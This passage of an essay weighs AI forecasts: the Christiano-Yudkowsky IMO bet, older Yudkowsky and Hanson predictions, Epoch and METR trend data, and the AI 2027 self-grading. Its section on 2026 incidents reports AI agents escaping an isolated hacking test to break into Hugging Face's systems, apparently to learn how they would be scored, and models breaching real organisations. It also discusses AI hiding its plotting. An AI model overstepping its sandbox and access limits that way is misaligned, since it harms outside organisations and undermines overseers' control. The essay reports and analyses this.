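Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, meaning a doubling of the odds in his favour, because Yudkowsky had given it a 16 per cent chance and Christiano 8 per cent. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, which would have earned Christiano an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now put 67 per cent on Yudkowsky.

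A commenter thought this far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and would have moved the odds only from 1 to about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggested weights to a footnote. Yudkowsky was also too cautious compared with many other forecasters. Another commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent, and an online prediction market on the question stood at 58 per cent before one bettor pushed it down to 40.

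Christiano planned larger changes to his views. He expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He would also suspect that his forecasts in general were too narrow, which would support Yudkowsky's claim that the near future is hard to predict. But he warned that the bet could provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because so few people had worked on proving theorems by computer that there was almost no trend to extend.

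The contest turned out to be a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems the models solved, and 50 to the sixth, a level only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. Google had already announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30. Christiano had worried in 2022 that with four contests to choose from, an AI might win gold through a lucky set of easy problems, and this is roughly what happened. The essay does credit the models with reliability, since each got five long proofs right with a single submission.

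*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) takes the result much more seriously, because both companies used general language models without outside tools. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that a contestant's score can depend enormously on extra time, hints or submitting the best of many attempts. He declined to comment on results whose methods the companies hadn't disclosed beforehand.

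Even forecasts from the same summer disagreed. Prediction market prices implied that an AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2025. But a comment under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes an essay from before the contest, whose author gave AlphaProof, one of DeepMind's 2024 systems, a 70 per cent chance.

Yudkowsky therefore deserves some credit for expecting faster progress in mathematics than Christiano did. The bet has almost no bearing on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, a question neither man had linked to the IMO.

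### Yudkowsky's older forecasts

Yudkowsky says he came off better than Hanson in their 2008 debate. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) complains that Yudkowsky implies he has a good forecasting record without having published forecasts that anybody can score. Kokotajlo answered that Yudkowsky barely has a track record and hadn't quite claimed one, though he thought Yudkowsky had been right to mock Metaculus for moving its AGI date so sharply in 2022. The date moved because of Gato, a DeepMind model that could both chat and play games. One Metaculus forecaster, who had moved his own forecast from 2034 to 2026, explained that the question required a single system that could do both, and he had doubted anybody would bother to build one.

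In the same discussion, Christiano said Yudkowsky had clearly beaten Hanson in their 2008 debate on how soon AI would become powerful, and on whether general methods would beat systems that engineers had built for one task at a time. Hanson had expected machines to use Cyc, a hand-written database of common-sense facts, well before they could learn from ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing first.

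But Christiano thought that a sudden takeover by a small group, the debate's main subject, looked even less plausible in 2022 than in 2008, because AI projects already cost billions of dollars and the best results came mostly from scale. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the release of GPT-3, so ten very good people might still keep up. Ten months later another participant counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders.

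Yudkowsky was also sceptical about neural networks. In 2008 he ridiculed the idea of teaching a machine chess by training a network on won and lost games. AlphaGo's makers did something close to this with Go. One of their networks, choosing moves without any search, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong conventional program. Habryka replied that AlphaGo at full strength also relied heavily on searching ahead. Yudkowsky's scepticism was a fairly clear mistake about the path to advanced AI, as was the prediction about computing power that Bensinger concedes was wrong.

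Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem of friendly AI was communication, because no set of examples could fully convey an idea like "good". Today's language models have picked up such ideas from text far better than he suggested, and critics think this should have made him more optimistic about where AI ends up. Bensinger answers by citing an early MIRI paper, published years before chatbots understood much. *The Value Learning Problem* said that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. MIRI's supporters add that understanding what people approve of is easier than understanding what they would value after long reflection. The success of language models weakens the 2008 argument about communication, but it doesn't test whether a machine that understands its designers' intentions will act on them.

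Yudkowsky's best claim to credit is that he took AGI seriously when most experts ridiculed it. One admirer on LessWrong gives him a great deal of credit for this, but gives more to Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who forecast dates long in advance. In 2008 Legg's median date for AGI was 2028. Moravec based his forecast on the growth of computing power, so he did predict a path to the endpoint. People still dispute whether AGI has arrived. The admirer also notes that for each forecaster who looks right in hindsight, there were dozens who don't.

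A fair count would have to include the forecasts Yudkowsky made before 2002, which Christiano calls "insane" and sets aside. It would also have to settle what some of his later ones meant. Yudkowsky once guessed, very tentatively, that AGI would kill everyone before anybody commercialised self-driving cars. Passengers in several American cities can now pay for a taxi with no driver, so on an ordinary reading he was wrong. If he meant a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions, the guess could still turn out right. One of his defenders reasonably complained that Jotto999 applied a double standard by dismissing vague successes as no record at all while promoting an article about equally vague failures.

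### Gradualists who were too slow

Hanson's method produced some of the worst forecasts on either side. He asked researchers how far their field had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. His overall estimate was about 300 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, answered 5 per cent, which implies 400 years to get from the starting point to human ability. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles that her research had made famous, and he counted only one wrong answer.

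Christiano also underestimated the pace of progress, though by much less. In 2021 he said that the IMO challenge was significantly more than five years away and that Yudkowsky's dates for AI were generally too early. Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's IMO project, made a similar mistake as a student in 2021. He forecast that by July 2025 AI would score 30 per cent on MATH, a set of contest problems much easier than the IMO's, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

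These errors are mostly about dates. One commenter on the Olympiad bet observed that people confused late dates with smooth progress because Christiano believed in both. Progress can be both smooth and fast, so AI arriving early doesn't show that it arrives in jumps.

Christiano's forecasts of the path to advanced AI have been more accurate about spending and revenue. He expected companies to keep increasing their spending on AI and thought Yudkowsky underrated this. Their spending has since grown enormously. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations but has almost no economic value. He expected AI to have little effect on the world economy until it crossed a threshold. Later language models began earning billions of dollars a year while still making frequent mistakes, which is closer to what Christiano expected. The world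 economy hasn't come near doubling in four years, but neither man expected it to by now.

### Is progress getting choppier?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, is a partial test of whether progress is getting choppier, as Yudkowsky expects, or smoother, as Christiano expects. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

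Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before it, so anyone who extended the earlier trend in a straight line would have forecast too little progress. Since then the score has risen at a fairly steady rate. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated growth of about 15 points a year. At that rate, the score would have risen by about 16 points over the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, reaching 166, and the actual score was 167.

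Epoch had published the index by the end of 2025, so nobody chose it to make progress in 2026 look smooth. However, any average of many tests hides jumps in single abilities, just as an average over all board games would have hidden much of DeepMind's jump in Go. Epoch's tables also differ slightly between editions.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to useful work. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or about 3.6-fold growth a year, but every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other groups' later estimates of the doubling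 time are closer to four months.

METR's measure no longer works in the range where it would be most informative. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short. These tasks therefore can't show whether the horizon has jumped since then.

The record so far fits what gradualists expected slightly better, since progress sped up once and then followed a nearly straight line. This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky also expected straight lines until near the end, and nobody knows how far away that is.

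### Scoring *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how companies might build superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, later graded the story's claims about 2025. It found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story, while most of the claims without numbers were roughly on schedule.

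"AI 2027" forecast that coding agents would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025. The best models that August solved about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent of the expected pace, a stage forecast for two years after publication would take about three. The forecasters had named 2027 as their single most likely year, with somewhat later median dates, so the slower pace surprised them less than the title suggests.

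An obvious weakness of the grading is that the forecasters did it themselves. But other people can check the same numbers and estimate how much too fast the forecast was, even though the forecasters fear much the same outcome as MIRI. We can't use the grade to judge which of the two endings is more likely, because both follow from the same story of 2025.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR investigated and thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

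People who share MIRI's view can say they expect machines trained to finish long tasks to treat a security barrier as one more obstacle, as these agents did. Gradualists can point out that people discovered the intrusions, investigated them and tightened their controls. These agents also seem to belong in the middle region that Barnett and his colleagues expect AIs to pass through.

Neither side appears to have published a dated forecast of incidents like these. Such incidents are more likely if MIRI's argument about obstacles is right than if trained AIs reliably respect their limits, so they are some evidence for MIRI over people who expected AIs to respect those limits. They are much weaker evidence for MIRI over Christiano, who also takes seriously the risk of AI escaping control. The incidents count somewhat against the strongest version of the discontinuity view, in which people get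 no useful warning. But Yudkowsky had allowed in 2021 that an AI might plot openly before it learned to hide, and any AI that hid successfully would be missing from the record of incidents.

### Studies of long-range forecasts

Researchers have learned surprisingly little from studying how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, this is because many old forecasts are too vague to score and few forecasters gave probabilities. One vague forecast, from 1964, was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Some forecasts were precise and nearly right. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, but a steady trend made that fairly easy to predict.

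The best evidence on how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political and economic forecasts. In his 2005 results, forecasts three to five years ahead were less accurate than those one or two years ahead, though Open Philanthropy found the difference smaller than people often suggest. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by then, and no 25-year ones.

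In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports on predictions that three science fiction writers made outside their fiction about the world at least 30 years ahead. He chose these writers because they had become famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% |
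| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% |

These scores leave out ambiguous cases, and they depend on how hard the predictions were. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks the overall record is respectable for people who were mostly guessing.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate the further ahead he looked. About half of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 were at least weakly true, but of those he made for 2019, almost three times as many were false as true. His predictions had deadlines, as Kahn and Wiener's did, so Yudkowsky and Soares would count most of them as hard calls about timing.

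None of these studies compares forecasts of how a process ends with forecasts of its middle, so we can't use them to judge whether endpoints are easier to predict. They do provide some evidence of overconfidence. Open Philanthropy's researcher reads Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90 to 95 per cent confidence in each of their forecasts, about twice the share that judges rated accurate. Karnofsky draws the milder conclusion that people can make interesting long-range forecasts with a fair chance of being right but tend to state them far too confidently.
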